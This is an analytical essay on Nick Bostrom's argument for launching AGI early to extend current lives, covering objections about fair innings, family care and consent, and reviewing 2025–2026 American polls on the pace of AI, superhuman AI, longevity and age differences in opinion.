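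If years after 70 don't count, a 20-year-old who would otherwise be sure of reaching 70 has 50 years to lose and none to gain, so she should accept no risk for the sake of longevity alone. If life after AGI were twice as good, her break-even risk would be 50%, compared with about 98% if years after 70 count in full (own arithmetic).

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view that people stop valuing more years once they are old. He suspects that those who find it appealing are confusing age with the illness, loneliness and loss of friends that usually come with it. Someone restored to youthful health, among friends who also expect to live, would have no reason to stop valuing more years at 70. He also points out that old people rarely agree with the view. In a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining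 year for excellent health. People deciding on their behalf expected them to give up more. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

This is a convincing argument about how much a year is worth to the person living it. But the study fits poorly with Bostrom's argument elsewhere that the sick should accept more risk because life after AGI would be so much better for them. These patients would give up little time for better health. A patient who would trade at most one month in 12 for excellent health values it at no more than about 1.09 times his present condition (own arithmetic). Superintelligence might improve life in many ways besides health, but the study gives no support for a large factor.

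The bioethical idea of "fair innings" looks similar, but neither of Bostrom's reasons counts against it. He attributes the idea to the philosopher John Harris and the economist Alan Williams. On this view, someone who dies young has missed a fair share of life, and when medical care is scarce, people who have not yet had that share should come first. Bostrom notes that this is a claim about fairness between people. If lives of 500 years became normal, the fair share would presumably grow to match. An 80-year-old may value his next 50 years enormously, but on this view his claim to them ranks below a child's claim to reach adulthood.

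His objections to the full cup therefore do not refute the fair innings argument. That argument applies directly to the launch date, because an early launch risks the ordinary lifespans of the young for a chance to extend lives that are already long.

The fair innings argument doesn't always favour the young, because many people will die before 70 during any delay. A rough count treats everyone now under 65, about 7.2 billion people, as not yet having had a fair innings. Launching today at a 20% risk would kill 1.4 billion of them in expectation. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it will be 7% after ten years, which means about 500 million expected deaths. Another 300 million or so of them would die of ordinary causes during the wait. Waiting therefore leads to far fewer deaths, about 800 million against 1.4 billion (own arithmetic).

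### Parents, grandparents and grandchildren

A grandmother with little time left might still want a cautious launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have most of their lives ahead of them. Bostrom accepts this but replies that young people might also accept an earlier date for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

If people of every age have about as many others who care for them, counting that care multiplies everyone's interests by the same factor and leaves the best date unchanged. Bostrom notes that the very old may have outlived their friends while the very young have not met many people yet, so he sees no clear age difference in how many people care about someone. Under prioritarianism, he finds that counting this care pushes the date slightly later, because extra weight for the old also gives extra weight to the people they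 love, who are mostly younger.

Within a family, a shared launch date can require much more compromise from the young than from the old. Suppose an 80-year-old and their 20-year-old grandchild each value the other's life as much as their own, with a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year. The best date for them jointly is less than a year away. That is more than 20 years earlier than the grandchild alone would choose, but less than a year later than the grandparent would, because the grandparent is closer to death and has the more urgent need. If the grandparent has three 20-year-old grandchildren, the joint date is between four and five years away (own arithmetic, using American death rates).

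Bostrom gives no evidence that love between the generations is equally strong in both directions. Many parents would die for their children, but few would want their children to die for them. If the old care more about the young than the young care about them, that care delays the launch. Bostrom's discussion also covers only people now alive. Häggström complains that this leaves out his concern for future generations, and it also leaves out the children today's 20-year-olds hope to have.

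### What living people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, opened the forum debate with a broader version of this complaint. He argued that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world to go on, and that some want to live in a world they understand. In his view, Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's choice, because a planner who adds up life-years decides when to operate.

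Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the tradeoffs. He conceded that the question of wanting the world to continue belongs to the impersonal analysis, which he had left for later. He said AI might help people understand the world, since most already live among devices they can use but not explain. Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, without its restrictions, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

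Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was Bostrom's most persistent critic there, compared the paper's moral starting point to that of somebody who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. He also argued that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality until one of those bets ended the species.

Under Bostrom's test, a person with 40 years left needs a success chance of about 3% for a gamble on 1,400 years to be worth taking, which rules out tiny chances. A 5% chance would pass, even though a generation that took that bet would most likely leave nobody to come after it.

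Another commenter defended the moral starting point, arguing that people who care only about those who exist are often altruists who don't find it obvious that creating new happy people helps anyone. This answers the charge of selfishness but not Kulveit, who was talking about the wishes of people who already exist.

Another defender of Bostrom argued that those wishes are weak. He said that people are having fewer children, discounting the future heavily in financial decisions, and choosing cheap fuel over climate policy. He also cited Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the plainest way do not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. But people can still think extinction terrible without thinking it uniquely bad, and their concern doesn't have to override everything else to affect the launch date. In the recalculation described earlier, people give up a tenth of their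 own life expectancy for later generations, and this moved the latest acceptable launch from months to more than a decade away.

### A risk for everyone or a certain death for most

In another footnote, Bostrom says that one could read the catastrophe probability more generally, as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A forum reader noticed that, in the simplest model, this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person faces the same odds in both cases, and a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 the average person has now.

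The reader argued that the certain version, which almost everyone would find monstrous, is better than the shared gamble. It leaves about 240 million survivors, who could have children and carry on whatever people value, while the gamble most likely leaves nobody. On this argument, anyone who cares even slightly about what comes after should find the gamble even worse.

Bostrom answered that the simplest model compares only life expectancies and that his later models take more into account. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the numbers matched. A lottery with a few winners produces very unequal lives, which some people object to even when everyone has the same chance.

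The point about inequality is fair, but the distinction between killing and allowing helps Bostrom less than it seems to. Particular people launch the AI knowing the risk, and in the bad case the launch kills everyone. The reader also replied that the comparison applies to the later models at lower risks. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, Bostrom's timing formula recommends launching when the risk is still 32% (own arithmetic from his equations gives the same figure). In the model, that is equivalent to choosing the certain deaths of about a third of everyone then alive.

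### Consent

Häggström's main objection concerns who gets to decide. He had argued in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that putting everybody at risk requires informed consent. He thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before the most momentous act in human history. He doesn't ask for unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

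An advocate of speed could reply that most people are confused about their interests and would accept the gamble if they thought it through. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't rule out paternalism in general, but he rejects it when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

Suppose people did vote, each selfishly and counting all years equally. At a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, everyone under about 75 does better by waiting, so more than nine in ten would reject an immediate launch. If they voted on a date, the median voter, aged about 40, would choose a delay of roughly 15 years, which is longer than the ten years that are best for the total (own arithmetic). A vote counts how many people want to wait, but doesn't reflect the higher stakes for the few who can't.

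So majority consent doesn't answer the old person's complaint. Those who will die during the delay can say that nobody asked them either. Two people in the forum debate disagreed about whether a delay harms those who die waiting. One argued that patients have a claim against the factory that gave them cancer, but not against the scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. The other, who favours acceleration, replied that a government that forces a pause on AI harms the people who need the cures, just as someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient.

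A legal pause is more like forcing the surgeon to stop at gunpoint than like the surgeon retiring, because it stops people who want to carry on. But the surgeon endangers only a patient who has agreed to the operation, while a launch would endanger billions of people who have not agreed to it. Those who want to launch therefore have a stronger duty to get consent than those who want to wait, although this will be little comfort to a person of 80.

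Bostrom's reply to Kulveit was more resigned. He expects processes that are neither morally optimal nor especially legitimate to determine the outcome, so he sees the practical question as how various people might nudge it. Häggström guesses that the average person would think it absurd to ask what risk of dying in 2030 is worth taking for a life of 1,000 years. Pollsters have asked large samples of the public simpler questions about the pace of AI.

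## What the public says when asked about the pace of AI

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast, and hardly any say it is moving too slowly. Pollsters usually ask this without mentioning a possible cure for ageing or a risk of extinction, so the answers bear only indirectly on Bostrom's argument. They show which way people lean, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the other answers respondents can choose.

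### Too fast, too slow or about right

According to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, ran the survey from 17 to 23 February 2026.

From 9 to 11 May, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Of these, 71% said it was moving too fast, 27% at the right pace and 2% too slowly.

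The answer options probably explain most of the apparent eight-point rise in under three months. Pew let people say they weren't sure, while YouGov's table for May lists no such answer. YouGov (2026) reports that when a similar question was asked three weeks later, 65% said too quickly, 22% about right and 1% too slowly, which leaves about 12% who chose none of these. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a forum post about a 2023 American survey, provides an older baseline. The last column of the table leaves out people without an opinion (own arithmetic).

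| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS survey, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | none listed | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |

On this measure opinion barely moved between February and June. It may have hardened since 2023, though the samples and wording differ.

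People who say AI is moving "too fast" may have different complaints in mind. YouGov (2026) reports that in the May poll, 64% of people thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and about half were at least somewhat worried that it would replace jobs their family depends on. Many of those who want a slower pace may be thinking of work rather than survival. The public's doubt about shared gains also bears on Bostrom's premise that the medical benefits of superintelligence would reach people generally.

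In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens whether they agreed with a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him: "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die." The tables from Economist/YouGov (2026) show that 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and 28% gave no view. YouGov concluded in its write-up that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, but the answers don't support this, because a person who puts the risk at one in five should also disagree with a claim that death is certain.

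Wanting AI to slow down is also compatible with the person-affecting argument, which favours some delay for most people at a starting risk of 20%. A question about pace can't distinguish people who want a few more months from those who want 20 years or never want AGI at all.

### Rules at the price of speed

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should prioritize "maintain[ing] rules" on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower progress, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

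Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants to keep the United States ahead in technology and has no obvious interest in slowing AI down. But the wording favors the cautious answer, because data security is popular in itself and "maintain" suggests rules that already exist. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026 and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. Several of its questions included arguments from both sides. The institute describes its work as independent, but it wrote its report for policymakers and titled it *The AI Safety Majority*, so its question wording needs closer reading than Pew's.

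The AI Policy Institute told poll respondents that some leaders want the government to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while others fear the release of dangerous models without review. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 69% wanted more focus on safety review, 19% wanted more focus on opportunity and 12% weren't sure. The institute also asked about federal testing for national-security risks and included critics' argument that it could slow American AI development. Support was lower, at 59%, with 23% opposed and 18% unsure. Across eight questions on federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

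Losing "speed" or "innovation" is mild compared with the harm Bostrom sees in delay, the death of people who could have been cured. Neither Gallup nor the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they would accept delay if it meant those deaths.

### Standards, a ban or nothing

The AI Policy Institute also offered voters three policies, two at a time:

- **No regulation.** Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and companies that make AI models would face no additional rules.
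- **Regulatory guardrails.** Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people making bioweapons with them and to stop the models evading human control.
- **Ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved such systems safe.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
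|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |

Support for the same ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the higher figure as opposition to unregulated AI more than support for prohibition, and that seems right. It also found that support for a local ban on data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with guardrails.

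The report's claim that its central questions presented regulation together with the counterargument is less well supported. The published wording of these three choices includes no argument against guardrails. When the institute did include objections to oversight, support was below 78% but always above half.

Answers to other questions in the survey also make it risky to base a policy on any single result. Of the same voters, 82% agreed that AI companies should hold off on smarter-than-human systems until they can show they can control them. So at least 48% must have both agreed with that and preferred guardrails to a ban (own arithmetic). These answers don't contradict each other, because the ban would cover any system stronger than today's, including many that are not smarter than people. But both policies would hold back development until somebody had shown it to be safe, and holding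 off on smarter-than-human systems drew four times as much support as the ban. Questions that ask people to agree with a reassuring statement, without offering an alternative, tend to produce high numbers.

### Superhuman AI

Fewer pollsters ask about the technology Bostrom has in mind. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about it from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It gave respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and asked about benefits as well as risks.

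In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of respondents wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI or to hold off until someone had proven that it was safe and that people could control it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, which leaves about 31% who gave neither answer. For expert-level AI, 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe and 17% wanted it never to be developed.

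Combining people who answered "never" with those who answered "not until safe" hides an important difference. Someone who would never allow superhuman AI rejects Bostrom's bargain at any level of risk, while someone who wants it made safe first may be eager for the benefits. For expert-level AI, more than twice as many people would wait until it is safe as would never allow it.

"Proven safe" could also mean a very long wait. If a respondent takes it to mean a catastrophe probability below 1%, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, she is asking for a wait of about 28 years (own arithmetic). That is longer than the 23 years that suited the 20-year-old, and more than twice the best wait for the whole population. Few people answering an online survey are likely to have had 28 years in mind.

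The institute also asked people to rate reasons for and against development. Extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power rated highest among the reasons against, while solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance rated highest among those in favour. Few other polls presented both sides, but respondents rated each reason separately and were not asked how they would trade one off against another.

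### Staying ahead of China

American opponents of regulation often argue that it would give ground to China, and support for caution weakens when a pollster raises this. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. The question included the objection that such agreements could slow progress while China continued without restrictions. Support was 55%, lower than for any of the eight questions on federal oversight, with 26% opposed and 19% unsure. Republicans were in favour by 49% to 33%.

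China may not account for the whole drop, because the same objection included a warning that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies, which some people would dislike even if there were no race.

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Gallup found that a similar share, 79%, called it important to have more advanced AI than other countries.

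The same Gallup respondents chose safety rules over speed by 80% to 9%, so at least 59% of Americans must want both an American lead and rules that slow development (own arithmetic). They may think the lead is secure, although in the Pew survey only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Or they may hope to lead by holding other countries back. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 64% supported export controls to limit the sharing of AI hardware and software with China, Russia and other adversaries.

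All these polls sampled Americans, who make up about 4% of the people whose lives count in the person-affecting argument (own arithmetic). People in countries where the public is more hopeful about AI, or where people die younger, might choose a faster pace.

### Longer life, as a separate question

Longer healthy life, the benefit Bostrom emphasizes, is popular when pollsters describe it generously. *my hobby: running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports informal American polls that its author paid for, with a few hundred respondents each. In early 2025, one asked whether people would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth" if they could change their minds later. 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% weren't sure. When the author asked whether technology for much longer healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, 35% said yes and 35% said no.

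The author also asked about building superintelligent AI, which 6% thought a good idea and 75% a bad one. If both samples represent the country, at least 41% of Americans would take endless youth and also oppose the technology that Bostrom expects to provide it (own arithmetic). They haven't necessarily weighed one against the other, because the questions were separate and, in the most recent run, only 35% thought that AI better than humans would ever be possible. The samples are also small, and the polling company's terms forbid the author to name it, so others can't easily check the results.

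People are less enthusiastic about longer life when it is described less generously. In a 2013 survey, Pew Research Center found that 56% of American adults would not want to live to at least 120. Pew's question was about a number of years and the LessWrong question was about perfect health, so people probably pictured very different lives.

A survey of 1,000 American adults commissioned by National Geographic comes closer to measuring a tradeoff. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 64% would accept a shorter life free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with frailty. This counts against treatments that prolong old age, but hardly at all against Bostrom's scenario, in which people stay young. After hearing that new longevity treatments might cause cancer or uncontrolled cell growth, 48% of respondents wanted clinical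 trials to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

So even when the stated purpose is longer life, more people choose caution than speed. But the question differs from a launch of superintelligence because it puts the danger on trial volunteers and omits the patients who would die before a cautious trial ended.

### How considered the answers are

An advocate of fast AGI could say that people give these answers without thinking and would change their minds if someone explained the harms of delay. This objection has some merit, since few respondents have ever had to weigh the risks of AI against the effects of their own aging.

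More people consistently favor slowing AI down than speeding it up. This holds across pollsters with different sponsors, in both parties, in every age group (though the strength of the preference differs between old and young), and when the question includes an objection. In 2023, according to the AIMS post, an AI Policy Institute poll found 72% for slowing AI down and 8% for speeding it up. In a version with more detail, support for speeding it up was 15%, but support for slowing it down was still 72%. The Future of Life Institute also found that respondents who knew more about AI saw more of its upsides and still wanted tighter safeguards, though the institute is a campaigning group.

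People can also have a sensible view on pace without estimating a probability. Most of us don't know how often clinical trials fail, but we still want drug companies to test new medicines. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 68% preferred a review of AI models, which the institute compared to the review of new drugs, and 20% preferred light-touch oversight.

Survey answers are harder to trust when they are used to measure how much people value something. McKeever reports that only 15% of respondents would give up their favourite food for ten extra healthy years, and only 16% would delay retirement. It is much more likely that respondents weren't treating the offer as real than that most of them value a favourite food above a decade of health. One reader of the LessWrong polls similarly said that some people answer no to any scenario they believe is impossible.

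Estimates of the danger vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience taken before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was in the range of 40% to 60%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, so it was bound to be more worried than most. But in the timing model, the best date for the population as a whole is today if the starting risk is 5%, and about 17 years away if it is 50%. Two people who both say that AI is moving too fast may therefore disagree by that much about the best date.

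I think the polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution than they believe they are getting, but poor evidence of how long a delay they would accept or how much risk they would tolerate.

### Longer life and extinction in the same question

None of these polls tests the person-affecting argument directly, because none offers much longer life in return for a stated chance of extinction. No representative survey that does so has come to light. The closest thing is a website, *should we build asi*, which asks visitors to imagine a global vote on building artificial superintelligence. In its scenario, there is a 90% chance that all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want and everyone becomes richer than the richest person alive today, and a 10% chance that every human being dies. The superintelligence is built only if a majority votes yes. The site shows no results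 beside the question, and votes from people who happen to visit would be weak evidence of public opinion.

The question is still useful because a self-interested voter's answer is easy to work out. If the alternative is never building superintelligence, a 10% risk is below the break-even risk at every age considered here, even for the 20-year-old who discounts future years at 3%. A majority against the bargain would therefore suggest that people care about more than their own life-years, unless they were hoping for a safer version in, say, ten years. A voter could reasonably say no for that reason, and the site doesn't account for it.

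Companies don't appear to be asking either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, found no evidence in one policy that the company had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that efforts to govern AI have largely skipped the question of what balance of risk and benefit society accepts. It contrasts this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, that safety thresholds had to account for public attitudes and values.

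To test the argument properly, a survey would have to offer more than one launch date. Respondents could choose between a launch now with a 10% chance that everyone dies, a launch in ten years with a 3.5% chance, and no launch at all. These figures assume that safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year. Waiting ten years would raise a 20-year-old's chance of reaching the long life from 90% to about 96%, so self-interest alone could explain her vote to wait. The same wait would cut an 80-year-old's chance from 90% to about 42%, because more than half of people that age die within ten years (own arithmetic, using American death rates). If most 80-year-olds still voted to wait, they would be putting something ahead of their own remaining years.

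## Older and younger respondents in the same polls

If people judged AI only by their own remaining years, older people should favor speed more than younger people. At a starting risk of 20%, an immediate launch was best for people over about 75, a group that includes roughly four in ten Americans over 65. A poll's oldest group should therefore include many people for whom an immediate launch is best, and its youngest group hardly any.

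Most polls that report age groups show the opposite pattern or no pattern.

### The age gap, poll by poll

The 2025 Axios Harris poll has the largest gap between age groups. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. Support for slower development rose with age from 63% of millennials to 77% of Generation X and 91% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964). Generation Z, the youngest group, was more cautious than millennials, at 74%.

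In the May 2026 poll for the Economist, YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. A third of the under-30s thought the pace was about right, the largest share of any age group. In YouGov's poll three weeks later, 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

Two other results don't fit. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found almost no difference between age groups, with 61% to 65% of each saying AI was advancing too quickly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace, though majorities of both groups wanted caution.

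| Poll | Cautious answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Develop AI slowly | 74% | 91% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development | higher | lower |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Advancing too quickly | 61–65% in all groups | 61–65% in all groups |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Moving too fast | 64% | 79% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Regulation is urgent | 69% | 84% |

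### Why the polls disagree

The wording of the December question probably explains the Fox News result. Fox News (2025) asked what the top priority of American AI policy should be, and described speed as a way to keep a global lead "ahead of China and other nations". The alternative was careful development to address risks within the United States. Men, Republicans and conservatives also leaned further towards speed than women, Democrats and liberals did, as one would expect if many respondents saw the question as one about national rivalry. Older voters could pick the fast option without any view on what AI might do for them.

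Five months later the pattern reversed. When Fox News asked how urgent it was for the government to address AI regulation, 84% of voters over 65 called it extremely or very urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30. Both polls sampled voters, so the type of sample can't explain the reversal, but chance might explain some of it. The December poll had 1,001 respondents, of whom perhaps 130 were under 30 and 270 were over 65. With groups of those sizes, a gap of less than about eight points could plausibly be chance (own arithmetic), and Balara gives no age percentages for this question.

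Pew's flat result may hide an age gap like YouGov's, because Pew Research Center (2026) let people answer "not sure". On Pew's question about AI's effect on society, 21% of people over 65 were unsure, compared with 8% of those under 30. If each group was as unsure about pace as about AI's effect on society, and 63% of each said "too quickly", then among people with an opinion, about 80% of the older group and 68% of the younger group would have said so (own arithmetic). YouGov's May poll, which did not offer "not sure", found 79% and 64%. The match depends on that assumption about who was unsure, but it suggests that the two polls differ less than they appear to.

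The wording of the Axios Harris question encourages cautious answers, since few people will say they would rather companies got something wrong. The wording can't explain why boomers chose caution more often than millennials, because everyone answered the same question. The question also comes closest to describing what older people would actually give up by choosing caution, because it mentions delayed breakthroughs.

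These polls don't isolate the effect of ageing. Each one compares people born in different decades, who grew up with different technology, while the argument from remaining years is about how one person's interests change as she gets older. The age groups are also broad. Most boomers were under 75 in 2025, so many of them would gain by waiting. But self-interest alone should still have made boomers less patient than millennials.

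### The young have cooled

Young Americans have quickly become more negative about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a survey series with Bentley University, found that 47% of adults under 30 believed AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The latest rise was the largest of any age group. Over the last year, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

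*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found the same ordering in Pew's data. Among people under 30, 48% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

The number of years people have left can't explain a rise of 11 points, because a 25-year-old has about as many as a year ago. The result otherwise fits the argument from remaining years, since the young have the most to lose in a catastrophe. A sudden increase in fear of extinction could explain the rise, but Gallup's other results suggest distrust of companies and worry about work instead.

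Young people are not consistently gloomier about AI than older people. In its June poll, YouGov found that adults under 45 were more likely to expect AI to affect their own lives positively than negatively, by 45% to 32%, while older adults leaned negative, by 38% to 31%. In Pew's survey, 37% of under-30s expected AI to harm them and 20% expected it to benefit them. The two polls used different age bands, but people aged 30 to 49 also leaned negative in Pew's data, so the bands can't fully explain the difference. Pew also asked about the next 20 years and offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer. Young people may well enjoy AI now and still dread its effect on their careers over that period. In a January poll, Fox News (2026) found that 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them so far and 28% said it had harmed them.

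### Bostrom's explanations

Bostrom expected polls to be a poor guide to who would gain or lose from an early AGI launch. In a note to his discussion of age, he says the factors that determine this "need not be consistently reflected in stated preferences". People may disagree about how risky AGI is or how good life would be afterwards. They may care about a grandchild, or about generations not yet born. Some may want AGI sooner for glory, profit or influence. People may also misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer they think sounds respectable.

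These explanations are sensible, but together they could account for any result. If older respondents had favored speed, that would have confirmed the theory, and since they didn't, one of the explanations is assumed to apply. The explanations are useful only if each can be checked against something else the polls measured.

Different beliefs pass that check best, since older people expect less of AI. In the June poll, 48% of adults under 45 thought that AI reasoned at least as well as humans, compared with 31% of older adults. In May, YouGov found that 45% of under-30s thought AI was likely to create economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. People who doubt that AI is clever and that its benefits will reach them have little reason to want it developed faster.

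On Bostrom's numbers, though, an older person's doubts about AI would justify opposing a launch only if they were almost total. Suppose an 80-year-old with 9.4 years left must choose between a launch today at a 20% risk and no launch ever. If she counts all 1,400 years the treatment would give her, the launch is worth it as long as she sees at least about a one in 600 chance that success would bring her the treatment (own arithmetic). Very few people who doubt AI would put the chance lower than that. More likely, they never multiply a small chance by 1,400 years, or they don't want the 1,400 years.

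The effect of caring for others is harder to test. Balara reports that mothers were more cautious than fathers in the December poll, a difference that having children does not by itself explain. A good test of Bostrom's grandparent example would compare grandparents with childless people of the same age.

### Risk aversion

Older people may dislike risk more than younger people do. In *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* (2016), the psychologists Rui Mata, Anika Josef and Ralph Hertwig compared the answers of about 147,000 people in 77 countries. Willingness to take risks declined with age in the great majority of countries. In countries with more hardship, such as high infant mortality or many homicides, people were more willing to take risks and the decline with age was less steep.

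On the person-affecting argument, people with less to lose should gamble more. The hardship finding fits this well, but the decline in risk-taking with age does not, since older people have fewer years to lose. Their greater caution doesn't seem to come from a calculation about remaining time.

Risk aversion in Bostrom's technical sense can't close the gap either. An 80-year-old with nine years left would refuse a now-or-never launch at a 20% risk only if her risk aversion were about 0.96 or higher on his scale. Bostrom sets it at 0.26 and goes no higher than 0.35. At 0.96, 1,400 years are worth only 1.25 times as much to her as nine (own arithmetic). Under his equations, older people should still prefer to hurry even if they are more risk-averse by any ordinary amount.

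The dislike of risk that people report in surveys may instead be closer to wariness of novelty or of strangers making decisions for them. Someone with that wariness could say AI is moving too fast without thinking about her own lifespan. An older person who feels this way is not obviously mistaken, because other people do control the pace of AI.

### Jobs and familiarity

Young people could want AI to develop more slowly because they worry about jobs rather than survival. Gallup found that 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 62% a year earlier. The share who expected it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar shift among Americans overall, 70% of whom expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025.

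Young people stand out more when asked about their own work. In the May poll, 60% of under-30s were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, compared with 51% of all adults. CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses in general, and suggested that this was because they knew AI better. But Fox News (2025) found in November that 24% of voters aged 45 to 54 were extremely or very concerned about losing their own jobs to AI within five years, among the highest shares of any group.

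Job fears probably account for much of young people's recent loss of enthusiasm for AI, but they make the overall age pattern harder to explain. Retired people have no job to lose, yet they were the most likely to tell YouGov that AI was moving too fast.

Using AI more doesn't reliably make people approve of it. According to Pew Research Center, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those over 65, and two thirds of the young have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with a fifth of the old. People who use a tool daily may find it less alarming, which would explain why the young are more content with the pace of AI. But in Gallup's survey, familiarity rose in every age group while opinion worsened, and it worsened most among the young, who use AI most. Use may give people more definite views, which would fit Pew's finding that young people are more often negative and old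 people more often unsure.

Both explanations concern today's AI. The person worried about her job and the person who has never used a chatbot may never have considered an AI that could end ageing.

### Whether people want the extra centuries

The argument for speed depends on old people wanting to live much longer. In a 2013 Pew poll of more than 2,000 adults, most said they would not want treatments that let them live to 120. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years across the whole sample and, according to Demo Memo's *Living to Age 120* (2013), also among people aged 65 and over. The survivors of that older group are now at least 78, so they are among the people with the most to gain from an early launch.

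People may have understated their own wish to live longer. Pew Research Center found that 68% thought most other people would choose to live to 120, far more than said they wanted to themselves. Pollsters sometimes ask what others would do because respondents find it easier to attribute an embarrassing wish to somebody else, and this is the kind of gap one would expect if Bostrom's remark about respectable answers is right. Alternatively, respondents may have been wrong about what other people want.

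They also had reasons to hesitate beyond their own lives. By 51% to 41%, they thought dramatically longer lives would be bad for society. According to Pew Research Center (2013), large majorities also expected longer lives to strain natural resources and only the wealthy to get them. Someone who believes the treatments will go to the rich can't count on any of the 1,400 years, even if she wants them.

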